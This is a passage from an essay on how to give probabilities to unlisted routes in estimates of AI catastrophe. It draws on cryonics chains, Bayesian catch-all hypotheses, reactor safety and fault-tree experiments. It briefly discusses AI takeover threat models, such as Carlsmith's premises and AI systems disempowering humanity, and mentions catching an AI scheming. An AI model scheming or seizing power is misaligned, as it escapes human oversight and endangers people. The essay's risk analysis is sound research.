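An "other" entry can also lower an estimate. Cryonics companies freeze people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. In *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities*, Kaufman (2011) tried to estimate the odds of success for an American who signs up at about $300 a year. He listed the things that could go wrong, including several labeled "other", and multiplied the conditional chances of escaping each one.

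Such entries compound. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman recalls that the entries for "other reasons" in his first version added up to a 75% chance of failure, which alone cuts the chance of success to a quarter. Six separate entries of 20% would have almost the same effect, though none of them looks extreme.

His spreadsheet, *Cryonics Probabilties*, also includes a list by a commenter called jimrandomh, who gave "other" 0% and wrote "this list is exhaustive" beside it. The seven obstacles jimrandomh named leave a 29% chance of success. Giving "other" 20% would lower that chance to 23%, and giving it 75% would lower it to 7%.

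Kaufman later removed most of the probability from his "other" entries because discussion with readers had made him more confident that the list was exhaustive. He explained this in a comment on Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, which had cited his chain as an egregious example of that fallacy. Discussion with readers is reasonable evidence if many people look for a missing obstacle and find none, but it is weaker if they all think about the subject in the same way.

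Even after the cut, Kaufman puts the odds of success at about 1 in 1,500 in *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*, while five other people's estimates range from 2% to 65%. They disagree most about whether current methods preserve enough of the brain. This is a named obstacle, so they can argue about brain chemistry, which is easier than arguing about "other". Kaufman gives it a 95% chance of causing failure, and the others give it between 0% and 60%.

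Kaufman also considers unlisted routes to success. He gives physical revival, as opposed to scanning the brain and running it on a computer, less than a 0.1% chance "all on its own". He seems to mean that the remaining steps would reduce this chance much further, which would make it negligible. If 0.1% were the whole chance of success by that route, it wouldn't be negligible beside 1 in 1,500 (0.07%).

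In an estimate that multiplies the probabilities of the steps leading to catastrophe, an "other" obstacle would be an unlisted safeguard. If it had a 20% chance of preventing catastrophe, it would lower Carlsmith's estimate from 5.1% to 4.1%, while an "other" route would raise it. Readers therefore cannot interpret an entry labeled only "other" until they know whether it is a route to the outcome or an obstacle to it.

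| Form | Example | What a reader can check | What a reader can't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No entry | 2.76% estimate | Which routes have figures | How much risk the author sees elsewhere |
| Separate line | *The Precipice* | The size of the allowance | How much of it concerns AI |
| Survey option | 2020 survey of researchers | The share outside the named scenarios | What most respondents put there |
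| Yes-or-no splits | AI Safety Camp map | That the branches cover every future | Which routes the user had in mind |
| "Other" obstacle | Cryonics chain | How far it lowers the result | Whether the other figures already allow for it |

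## Whether unlisted routes can be given a probability

Ord puts the chance of an unforeseen human-caused catastrophe in the next 100 years at 1 in 30, and Carlsmith adds a percentage point or two for routes outside his premises. Philosophers of science have long disputed whether anyone can defend such numbers, because the numbers partly cover possibilities nobody has described. Reactor engineers have the same problem with accidents their models omit, but they can compare their predictions with a record of real accidents.

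### The catch-all hypothesis

Bayes's theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis H after someone observes evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of hypothesis H before seeing the evidence E. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing that evidence if H is true. To find P(E), multiply the prior of every possible hypothesis by its likelihood and add up the results. The sum is wrong if the list of hypotheses is incomplete, so the list has to end with "none of the above", which the philosopher Abner Shimony called the catch-all hypothesis. Probabilities add up to one only if they cover every possible hypothesis, and the statistician George Barnard said in a 1962 exchange with Leonard Savage, reprinted in *The "catch-all" factor* (Barnard, 2015), that nobody could ever list them all.

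Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has disease A (60%), disease B (30%) or some disease that medicine hasn't identified (10%). A blood test gives a strange result, which 2% of patients with A and 1% of patients with B would get. How likely is the result if the patient has an unknown disease? The doctor's conclusion depends heavily on the answer:

| Chance of the result under an unknown disease | Disease A | Disease B | Unknown disease |
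|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75% | 19% | 6% |
| 10% | 48% | 12% | 40% |
| 50% | 18% | 5% | 77% |

The doctor has no good way to choose a row. The right figure is an average over all the unidentified diseases, weighted by their probabilities, and calculating it would require knowing what those diseases are and what they do to blood. Starting with a very small catch-all doesn't remove the problem. If its prior were 1% instead of 10%, with A and B still two to one, the 50% figure would raise its probability to 23%. Fitelson and Thomason (2008), in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore*, discuss when it is safe to leave out alternatives that look this implausible.

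Disease A is four times as likely as disease B in every row. Wesley Salmon's solution, in *The Appraisal of Theories*, was to use Bayes's theorem only to compare theories, because the likelihood under the catch-all then cancels out. Such a comparison is often enough for a scientist choosing between two theories. It could also help show which of two named routes to an AI catastrophe is more likely, but it can't give the total risk.

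Like Ord's entry for unforeseen risks, the catch-all loses a possibility whenever someone identifies it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the possibility is a newly discovered disease. The philosopher John Earman worried about where the new hypothesis gets its probability. If the catch-all starts at 10% and each new disease takes half of the probability left in it, the fifth disease starts at about 0.3%, however plausible it looks.

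Probability chains have a milder version of this problem. To calculate the remainder, an author needs the chance of catastrophe when a step fails, which is also an average over possibilities that nobody has fully listed. But knowing which step failed tells the author something about those possibilities. For instance, if Carlsmith's second premise is the first to fail, people could build powerful planning systems but have no strong incentive to. The author can think about how dangerous such a world would be without listing everything that could go wrong in it.

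The problem is worse for anyone who wants to revise the remainder as evidence comes in. Ten years without a serious AI accident would lower the remainder if the unlisted routes mostly begin with smaller accidents, but would barely change it if they mostly resemble gradual disempowerment, which could look peaceful for decades.

### Unconceived alternatives

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp* that the catch-all deserves a lot of probability. Scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists accepted, even though those theories fitted the evidence then available as well as the prevailing theory did. Stanford calls such theories unconceived alternatives, and infers that today's fundamental theories probably have some too.

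Ord and colleagues use Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth as an example of a failed theory, and it shows how much a gap in knowledge can matter. Kelvin used the Earth's temperature and the way it conducts heat to calculate that it was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody then knew about radioactive decay, which produces additional heat. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, so Kelvin would have had to allow for an answer more than 100 times larger than his own, and nothing he knew suggested so large an allowance.

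Experts can also overlook something even when they know the basic theory and the stakes are high. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because their model left out a contribution from lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

These cases are good reasons to expect surprises from AI, but they don't justify making the catch-all term as large as the probability of a surprise. Something nobody has thought of may be a safeguard, or may have nothing to do with catastrophe. If 40% of futures unfold in ways nobody has thought of, and 5% of those end in catastrophe, they add two percentage points to the risk.

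Surprises also matter less, and Stanford's argument is less relevant, when the steps of an estimate are broad. Kelvin's calculation required a particular account of the Earth's heat. Carlsmith's fifth premise requires AI systems to take power from nearly all of humanity but doesn't specify how, so a takeover by a method nobody has imagined could still satisfy it.

### When a search finds nothing

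If important unlisted routes exist, people who look for them should sometimes find one. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, examine the reverse inference: scientists search hard for an alternative to a theory, fail to find one, and become more confident in the theory. Physicists reasoned this way about the Higgs mechanism for decades before they could test it. In the paper, a theory is "adequate" if it agrees with all past and future observations, and the argument needs five assumptions:

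1. If someone already knows how many alternatives exist, learning that a search failed doesn't change the probability that the theory is adequate.
2. The difficulty of the search is independent of the number of alternatives.
3. More alternatives never make a failed search more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
4. More alternatives never make the theory more likely to be adequate.
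5. The person thinks that at least two different numbers of alternatives are possible, and that the smaller number would make both an adequate theory and, at some level of difficulty, a failed search more likely.

Dawid and colleagues prove that under these assumptions a failed search raises the probability that the theory is adequate. With natural extensions of the third and fourth assumptions, the result holds even for someone who suspects there are infinitely many alternatives but isn't certain.

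The proof doesn't establish how much the probability rises, and a failed search is also evidence that the problem is too hard. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that a list of AI routes is essentially complete and, independently, a 50% chance that any missing route would be hard to find. A search would find an easy-to-find route 80% of the time and a hard-to-find one 10% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the list is complete rises from 50% to 65%, but the probability that any missing route would be hard to find also rises, from 50% to 61%.

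Not all five assumptions fit a search for AI routes. The third and fifth seem safe. The fourth is reasonable on average, but one likely route matters more than twenty remote ones, so the number of routes is a poor guide to the risk. The first is doubtful because people probably notice the most likely routes early. If so, a failed search suggests that any remaining routes are improbable, even if there are many of them. But people can prepare for the routes they know about and not for the others, which has the opposite effect.

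The second assumption is the least plausible. A complicated technology that spreads through every part of society probably both has more ways to go wrong and makes each harder to foresee. *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) proves a more general version of the theorem that doesn't need this assumption, so the argument can still hold, but a failed search may be much weaker evidence. In the example above, if missing routes are always hard to find, the failed search raises the probability that the list is complete only from 50% to 53%.

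The argument also requires that the search failed. People looking for ways AI could cause a catastrophe of any kind, including some respondents to the 2020 survey and the AI Safety Camp team, have kept finding them. The search has found less within Carlsmith's narrower scope. He had heard of no unlisted routes that plausibly dominate the risk, and the best-known later ones fall outside his scope. This is some evidence that his remainder isn't most of the risk, but it barely helps to tell whether the remainder is one percentage point or four.

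The weight a failed search deserves depends on how many alternatives a person expected. Dawid and colleagues suggest basing that expectation on the record of similar theories in the same research program. If most of those passed later tests, alternatives were probably scarce. The philosopher Tushar Menon objected that the argument is significant only for someone who starts with implausible probabilities. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replied that the required probabilities are plausible in a successful research field. Estimates of AI catastrophe don't yet come from such a field, since no one has been able to check a list of routes against actual catastrophes. Dawid and colleagues concede that arguments in philosophy also lack a testing record, and AI risk estimates are closer to philosophy than to particle physics in this respect.

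### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues express their correction for flawed arguments as a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A published estimate gives only P(X | A), and when that estimate is tiny, the last term can be far larger. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. Almost any chance of an error in the reasoning is far larger than that.

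A safety study for an earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York, shows the effect with less extreme figures. Some people feared that it might create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth. The study put the risk below two in a billion per year. Its argument had around 30 steps, and Ord and colleagues point out that even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each would give a 0.3% chance that the argument was flawed. Suppose the yearly chance of disaster if it was flawed were one in a thousand. Then:

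P(X) = 0.997 × 0.000000002 + 0.003 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000003

That is three in a million, about 1,500 times the study's limit. Even if the chance of disaster given a flaw were only one in a million, the second term would exceed the first.

The study inferred safety partly from the survival of planets and stars under natural collisions. This reasoning was flawed because, even if such collisions could destroy planets, anyone considering the question would be on one that had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed the flaw when the collider had been running for five years. After correcting for it, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year, which is lower than the original limit.

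With the same two figures, the correction barely moves an estimate of 5%:

P(X) = 0.997 × 0.05 + 0.003 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0499

The estimate falls by about a hundredth of a percentage point. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) observes that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny", so this kind of swamping usually isn't the main concern with them.

But a 0.3% chance of a flaw is much too low for a forecast about AI. Ord and colleagues cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results were wrong, mostly because of rounding and copying errors. AI risk estimates, including those by Robins and by Cappelen and colleagues, contain such slips too. The theory behind an AI estimate could also be wrong, as Kelvin's was. If there is a 20% chance of a serious flaw, a 5% estimate becomes 4% plus a fifth of the risk that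 remains if the argument fails. The total is 4.2% if that risk is 1%, and 8% if it is 20%.

The correction can noticeably raise or lower an estimate of AI catastrophe. Its size depends on P(X | not A), which is as hard to judge as the probability of a blood test result given an unknown disease. Ord and colleagues admit that people have "very little idea" what this figure should be for the Large Hadron Collider.

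Using several arguments can reduce the dependence on any one of them. Mangano and a colleague gave three reasons not to fear black holes from the collider. Several physical theories imply that the holes would evaporate. If they didn't, they probably couldn't lose their electric charge, and charged black holes from cosmic rays would already have done visible damage. If that was also wrong, the age of certain stars shows that the holes would grow too slowly to matter. Each argument covers the case in which the previous ones fail. Two AI estimates protect much less against error if both rely on the same view of how future systems will behave, because one mistake could undermine both.

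The formula can also count unlisted routes twice. If "the argument is sound" means only that the step probabilities are right, a sound argument can still miss a route, so missing routes need a separate allowance. If it means that the product of those probabilities equals the whole risk, a missing route makes the argument unsound, so P(X | not A) already includes the extra danger.

### Completeness in reactor safety

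Engineers call this problem completeness. In 1975 the US government published the Reactor Safety Study, the first comprehensive analysis of how nuclear power plants might fail. Critics replied that no finite analysis can cover an infinite list of possible accidents, so they worried less about the accidents in the study than about the ones it missed.

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define a risk as a list of scenarios, each with a probability and a consequence. They complete the list with a category for every scenario not otherwise included, and ask what evidence bears on that category's probability. Analysts always have at least the evidence that no such scenario has happened yet, since they would have listed it if it had. Kaplan and Garrick argue that Bayes's theorem applies to this evidence as it does to any other.

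They also argue that an incomplete list of scenarios can't by itself count against nuclear power, because the alternatives have unlisted scenarios too. Someone who wants to build powerful AI could make the same argument. But the gaps needn't be equally large for building AI and not building it, and people have much more experience of a world without such systems.

A record with no accidents is weaker evidence than Kaplan and Garrick suggest, because the estimate drawn from it depends so much on the prior. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) estimates how often US nuclear plants will have a large, early release of radioactive material, meaning one that happens before emergency measures can protect people nearby. Engineers have studied this type of accident for decades, and none had occurred in about 3,840 reactor-years (one reactor-year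 is one reactor operating for one year). The paper's average estimate is 2 per 100,000 reactor-years, but its 90% range runs from 0.0002 to 10. With a prior that treats all accident rates as equally likely, the average would have been 26.

With that same flat prior, ten years without an AI catastrophe would imply about a 9% chance of one in the eleventh year. That figure comes almost entirely from the prior. Those ten years might be poor evidence about later ones, because some routes may open only when AI becomes more capable. And no one would be left to record a catastrophe that killed everyone, so anyone looking back will find that it hasn't happened.

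Large accidents at least allow a check on the predictions. The table gives rates of core damage, which is severe damage to a reactor's fuel.

| Source of the figure | Core damage accidents per 100,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|
| Predictions for three reactor designs offered to India | 0.01 to 0.07 |
| Risk studies of operating US plants | 0.4 to 10 (average 5) |
| US record: 1 accident in about 3,840 reactor-years | About 30 (90% range 1 to 80) |
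| World record: 8 accidents in 15,247 reactor-years | 52 |

The first and last rows come from Raju (2014), *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, and the middle two from Siu and colleagues. If the highest prediction in the first row had applied to every reactor in the world, the expected number of accidents would have been 0.01 instead of eight. Raju concludes that the record rules out such low rates, even if safety has improved exponentially over time or varies between regions.

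Siu and colleagues object that worldwide statistics treat all reactors as interchangeable, although designs and sites differ and plants have changed after past accidents. Comparing US studies with the US record avoids some of this problem. At the studies' average rate, the chance of at least one accident in 3,840 reactor-years would have been about 17%. The one accident that occurred, at Three Mile Island in 1979, is hardly enough to refute the studies. A 1981 comparison of *WASH-1400*, the 1975 study, with the record of light-water reactors, the type used in US plants, concluded that the study couldn't have underestimated the probability of a core melt. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on which reactors and predictions someone compares.

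It is even less clear how much of the gap comes from unlisted scenarios. The 2011 Fukushima accident accounts for three of Raju's eight, since he counts each damaged reactor separately. A tsunami disabled 12 of the plant's 13 backup generators. If each generator had an independent 10% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that exactly 12 would fail together is about one in 100 billion. But tsunamis were a known hazard, and an analyst could make the mistake of treating the generators as independent even with generator failure already on the list. Raju also argues that no one can foresee every improbable path to failure in a plant exposed to its surroundings. That is very likely true, but he doesn't estimate how many accidents such paths cause. Siu and colleagues report that risk studies typically don't quantify uncertainty about completeness.

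Near misses could provide better evidence than accidents because there are many more of them. Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has analyzed events at nuclear plants that could have led to core damage. One aim is to partly check the main accident scenarios that risk studies predict (Reyes 2006, *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program*). The Commission found 17 such events in 2004 and 15 in 2005.

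Statisticians have a simple way to estimate how much a record of near misses leaves out. If 12 out of 100 near misses are each the only example of their type, the chance that the next one will be of a new type is about 12%. Researchers could do the same with AI incidents, such as the break-ins that Anthropic reported. This would give an estimate for unlisted incidents based on data, but the types that appear in small failures may not be the ones that lead to catastrophes.

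### When to give a number

A single number is easiest to defend when it describes futures that people can picture. Dung is right that nobody can judge a set of scenarios without some idea of what it contains. But Carlsmith's allowance mostly concerns futures in which his second or third premise fails, and he can describe those. People may still judge such an "other" entry badly, a possibility psychologists have tested with fault trees. A number based on near misses would be better if someone could show that near misses and catastrophes have similar causes.

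A range usually represents what an author knows more accurately than a single number. Under Carlsmith's six probabilities, his second or third premise is the first to fail in about 44% of futures. If those probabilities are right and the other futures in which a premise fails add no risk, someone who thinks the risk within that 44% is between 0.5% and 10% should put the total at 5.4% to 9.6%. Kaplan and Garrick similarly argue, about reactors, that a single number is not enough to communicate a risk. Some philosophers likewise describe the catch-all with a set of probabilities instead of one.

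When nobody can connect a possibility to any particular group of futures, there is little basis for giving even a range of probabilities. An author can then multiply the probabilities of the listed steps, report the product as the risk from those steps, and say that the total risk is higher by an unknown amount. If the product is one in a billion, the author has no basis for calling that the total risk of catastrophe.

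People can often make a decision without knowing the probability of unlisted routes by working out how large it would have to be to change their minds. Ord and colleagues do this for the Large Hadron Collider. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, the probability of disaster has to stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw has to be below 0.15%. They see no good reason to be confident that it is.

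The same calculation works for AI. Suppose a regulator will accept a 1% risk of catastrophe. If the step probabilities in a chain multiply to 5%, and the regulator trusts them, the system exceeds the limit whatever the remainder is. If they multiply to 0.5%, the system stays within the limit only if the average risk across all the futures in which a step fails is below about one in 200. A developer who wants approval would have to argue for that figure. Being unable to think of other routes would support it only to the extent that the developer's past lists had proved complete.

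## Whether people undercount or overcount what a list omits

Psychologists have tested how well people judge what a list leaves out, mostly with everyday problems such as car trouble, and found that they usually assign too little probability to "other". This suggests that allowances like Carlsmith's for unlisted routes may be too small. But spelling out the ways something could happen also tends to make it seem more likely, so a long list of routes to catastrophe can lead people to overestimate the danger.

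### Why a car won't start

In the classic experiment, reported in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked college students to imagine 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start, and to estimate how many had each cause on a list. The full list named the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and mischief, and ended with "all other problems". Some students saw a list with three of the six named causes missing. The researchers warned all the students in the instructions that the named causes probably didn't cover all possibilities.

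*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the figures. The 93 students who saw the full list blamed the starting system for 19.5% of delays, the ignition for 14.4%, mischief for 5.1% and other problems for 7.8%. A group whose list lacked the first three should have given "all other problems" the sum of all four, 46.8%. They gave it 14% and divided the rest among the causes still on their list.

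| Who saw the shortened list | Missing causes | "Other" should have received | "Other" received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The first group of students moved only 16% of the missing causes' share into "other", and the second moved 28%. The mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average, moved 41%. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, which seems a little harsh. But only 16 mechanics saw the short list and 13 saw the full one, so chance could explain some of the difference between them and the students. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* later found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased, though they still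 didn't adjust completely.

The "should have received" column is based on the answers of other people who saw the full list, not on repair records. It shows that the groups were inconsistent, but not which was closer to the truth. Perhaps people who read the word "mischief" overestimate vandalism.

In a follow-up closer to the question about AI, people who saw a shortened list also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start for any reason. An incomplete list may therefore lower someone's estimate of the total risk as well as the share they give to "other".

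### Why "other" gets too little

The usual explanation is availability, the tendency to judge something likely if examples come to mind easily. Slovic and colleagues cite the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people living on flood plains rarely worried about losses larger than those from recent floods. These residents had trouble imagining a flood that had never occurred.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation against two others. The first was that the categories are ambiguous. If a prankster leaves a car's lights on overnight, the cause could be "mischief" or "battery", so when "mischief" is left off the list, people may assign some of its cases to "battery" instead of "other". The second was that readers find the list credible. They may assume that whoever wrote it included everything important, which would make a low figure for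 "other" a sensible inference.

To separate these explanations, Russo and Kolzow watched people come up with causes and sort causes into categories, and they varied how credible the story behind the list was. They concluded that availability is a broad threat to such estimates and that ambiguity adds to it when the categories are unclear. Credibility accounted for none of the shortfall.

If people assign too little probability to "other" because they can't think of what it includes, they should try to think of more causes before choosing a number. Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo reported in 1988 that managers made the same mistake about business problems, and that asking them to come up with more causes reduced the error.

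Slovic and colleagues also list what experts tend to overlook, which could serve as prompts. One example is a single event that disables several safeguards. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran close together. Another is how people respond to safety measures. Dams and levees make floods rarer but encourage building on the flood plain, so average yearly losses have risen. Someone forecasting AI catastrophe could ask whether one failure would defeat several protections, or whether a new protection would encourage developers to take larger risks.

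### Naming the parts of an event

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offer a more general explanation. They argue that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. If H is one hypothesis and A is the alternative, then:

Judged probability of H = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

Here s is support, meaning how strong the evidence for a description seems. Splitting H into named parts usually increases its support and so its judged probability, because each part reminds people of more evidence. Splitting A lowers the judged probability of H.

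The formula can measure the shortfall in the car experiment if we assume that the causes left on the shortened lists kept the support they had on the full list. On that assumption, "all other problems" had only about 19% of the support that its contents had when the full list named them. This was true for both groups of students, although their lists left out quite different causes. For the mechanics, the figure was about 35%.

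People might simply take a named item as a hint that the researcher thinks it important. Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking each person to estimate what share of couples have exactly as many children as the last digit of that person's phone number. An arbitrary digit couldn't be a hint, but the estimates for the ten digits still added up to more than 100%. They also found that the excess is smaller when people estimate frequencies instead of probabilities. Asking "in how many of 1,000 futures?" may therefore help, although the shortfall was still large in the car experiment, which used frequencies.

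Naming parts of a category doesn't always raise the estimate of its probability. In 2004 Steven Sloman and colleagues found that naming typical examples made little difference and that naming unusual ones lowered the estimate. People judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" less likely than death from "disease", apparently because the examples drew their attention away from heart disease and cancer. People might similarly give a lower estimate for an "other" entry illustrated with strange routes to catastrophe, such as deploying dangerous AI out of scientific curiosity, than for one with no examples.

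If support theory is roughly right, a chain tends to make people underestimate the chance of catastrophe, because it draws attention to each point where a catastrophe could fail to happen and lumps the other routes together. A list of dangers tends to make them overestimate it, since it names the routes and lumps together the reasons they might not lead to catastrophe.

In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman suggests a consistency check. If you put the chance of war at 50%, and the chances of war with Russia and war with China at 50% each, then either you expect the two wars to happen together or you really think war is more than 50% likely.

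### The multiple-stage fallacy

In the post that named the multiple-stage fallacy, Yudkowsky gives three reasons why chains produce low numbers, only one of which concerns unlisted routes:

1. Weak conditioning: people don't change their view of the world enough when they suppose that the earlier steps have happened.
2. Ignored alternative routes: the outcome might not require all the listed steps.
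3. Middling probabilities: people avoid figures close to 0% or 100%, so anyone can make an outcome look unlikely by adding steps.

Yudkowsky's main example is from August 2015, when the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to pass and gave each a 50% chance, which multiplies to 1.6%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 74%. Yudkowsky says missing routes don't seem to have played a critical role in this mistake.

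Weak conditioning alone could produce an error of this size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was a 20% chance that Trump was a strong candidate, with a 90% chance of passing any given stage, and an 80% chance that he was a weak one, with a 40% chance. Taken alone, each stage then has a 50% chance, just as Silver said (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5). But each stage he passes makes it more likely that he is strong:

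| Stage | Chance of passing if he passed the earlier ones | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 58% | 29% |
| 3 | 68% | 20% |
| 4 | 77% | 15% |
| 5 | 83% | 13% |
| 6 | 87% | 11% |

His chance of the nomination is 11%, about seven times the product of six 50% figures. After four stages his chance of passing the last two is 72%, close to what the markets said. None of this requires a second route to the nomination. (Of course, one surprising election can't show that 2% was wrong. Yudkowsky himself allows that a low starting figure might not have been crazy.)

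According to an argument from 2023, weak conditioning also matters more than missing routes in estimates of AI risk. Nearly any AI takeover would satisfy most of Carlsmith's premises, so the chain omits few routes. But the premises depend on shared assumptions. For example, someone who expects abrupt jumps in AI capability will tend to think both that alignment is hard and that a takeover would succeed. Consistent with this, Carlsmith's reviewers who gave one premise a high probability tended to give others high probabilities too. A skeptic who supposes that premise 3 is true is supposing that the pessimists were right about something important, and should therefore trust them more about premise 5, even without understanding their reasons.

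Moderate changes to Carlsmith's premises would outweigh his allowance for other routes. Raising premise 4 from 65% to 80% and premise 5 from 40% to 60% would bring his product from 5.1% to 9.5%, an increase of 4.4 points, compared with the one or two he added for other routes. The pattern among reviewers shows that people have general outlooks on AI, but it doesn't show that he should make those changes, because someone with a general outlook can still judge each premise correctly, assuming the earlier ones are true. Carlsmith had also listed biases that affect many-step arguments before choosing his final figures.

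The evidence that people favor middling probabilities is mixed. In the studies that Slovic and colleagues describe, people put annual US deaths from botulism at 183, when the real figure was 2, and deaths from heart disease at about 24,000, when it was 738,000. Both errors are toward the middle, which is the pattern Yudkowsky has in mind. But when people said how sure they were of their answers, they were overconfident. Answers that they gave odds of 1,000 to 1 were right only 81% of the time. Experts were also overconfident in one test, in which seven geotechnical engineers each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the height at which an embankment would fail. None of the ranges contained it.

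It isn't clear which habit is stronger when someone estimates a step toward an AI catastrophe. A forecaster could be too cautious to give one premise 95% and much too confident in giving another 5%.

Kaufman, whose cryonics estimate Yudkowsky also attacked, denies making any of the three mistakes. He says he conditioned each probability on the earlier steps. For example, he thought it unlikely that running a revived brain on a computer would be too expensive, because a world that had got that far would probably have cheap, powerful computers. He saw one main path to revival and no significant alternatives. He also says he wasn't adding obstacles to reach a skeptical conclusion, since he wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability would persuade him to sign up. He concedes that it is very hard to imagine a world in which several surprising things have already happened.

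A commenter on Yudkowsky's post explained why. Kaufman's figures implied about a 3% chance that a cryonics company would successfully freeze someone and keep them frozen. If that happened, one likely explanation would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make it more likely that someone develops revival technology. To condition properly, Kaufman would have had to consider explanations like this for around 30 figures.

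Kaufman also defends chains in general. Businesses estimate how many potential customers will buy something by multiplying the rates at each step, and he says this works much better than guessing the overall rate. Another commenter recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, used chains all the time. These are good reasons not to dismiss the method just for having several stages. But businesses can measure how many customers drop out at each step and correct their figures, while AI forecasters can't do this for the later steps of a catastrophe.

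### The same mistake in reverse

Adding steps can also inflate an estimate of risk, if the steps are things that must go right for people to be safe. Suppose someone argues that powerful AI will be safe only if 24 separate things go well. If each has a 95% chance, the chance of safety is 29%. For the chance of safety to be 90%, each would need a 99.6% chance, which few people would feel comfortable giving.

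One improvement in alignment might fix many of the 24 problems at once, and one flaw might cause many of them. An argument that treats such problems as separate could once have led people to conclude, wrongly, that nobody would build a good AI image generator. A skeptic could have listed everything the program would have to learn, such as what hands and birds look like and which colors go together, and doubted every item. But these weren't separate problems, because training a system to draw birds also helps it learn to draw other things.

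Lists of routes to catastrophe have the same weakness. If ten independent routes each have a 1% chance, the total risk is just under 10%. Someone who won't assign less than 5% to any of them will get a total of at least 40%. People rarely do this calculation explicitly. More often they say that things could go wrong in many ways and leave the reader to imagine the total.

Just talking about a remote danger may make it seem more likely. In the 1970s, researchers working on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, drew public attention to the hypothetical risk that new organisms would escape from laboratories. Slovic and colleagues report that leading researchers soon regretted this, because the scariest scenarios got the most publicity and many people forgot that they were hypothetical. But an increase in concern isn't necessarily an error, since people who had given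 the danger no thought may have underestimated it.

### Bentham's Bulldog's five stages

Both charges come up in a dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Reviewing the book, a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog gave five ways to avoid this:

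| Way out | Chance that it works if the earlier ones fail |
|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% |
| Ordinary training prevents catastrophic misalignment | 70% |
| More sophisticated alignment methods work | 70% |
| Near misses lead people to shut dangerous AI down | 60% |
| AI turns out to be unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% |

The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it. Each figure was explicitly conditional on the failure of the earlier ways out, and he thought the stages were less closely linked than Silver's. He added that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply the probabilities of everything an argument requires.

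Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that the estimate commits all three parts of the fallacy. His best evidence is for weak conditioning. Bentham's Bulldog is optimistic about the third stage partly because developers can shape an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good behavior. But by then the reader is supposed to assume that ordinary training, which includes reinforcement learning, has failed. Catching an AI scheming doesn't by itself make it aligned either, and if people shut the system down as a result, that belongs in the fourth stage.

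Harms asks why the second and third stages are separate. A 70% chance of success at each implies a 91% chance that at least one succeeds, so combining them changes nothing if the combined stage is also given 91%. But someone who had never seen the two stages separately might have said 80%, which would give a final risk of 5.8%, or 70%, which would give 8.6%. Support theory would predict a higher estimate of success when an author splits one stage into two.

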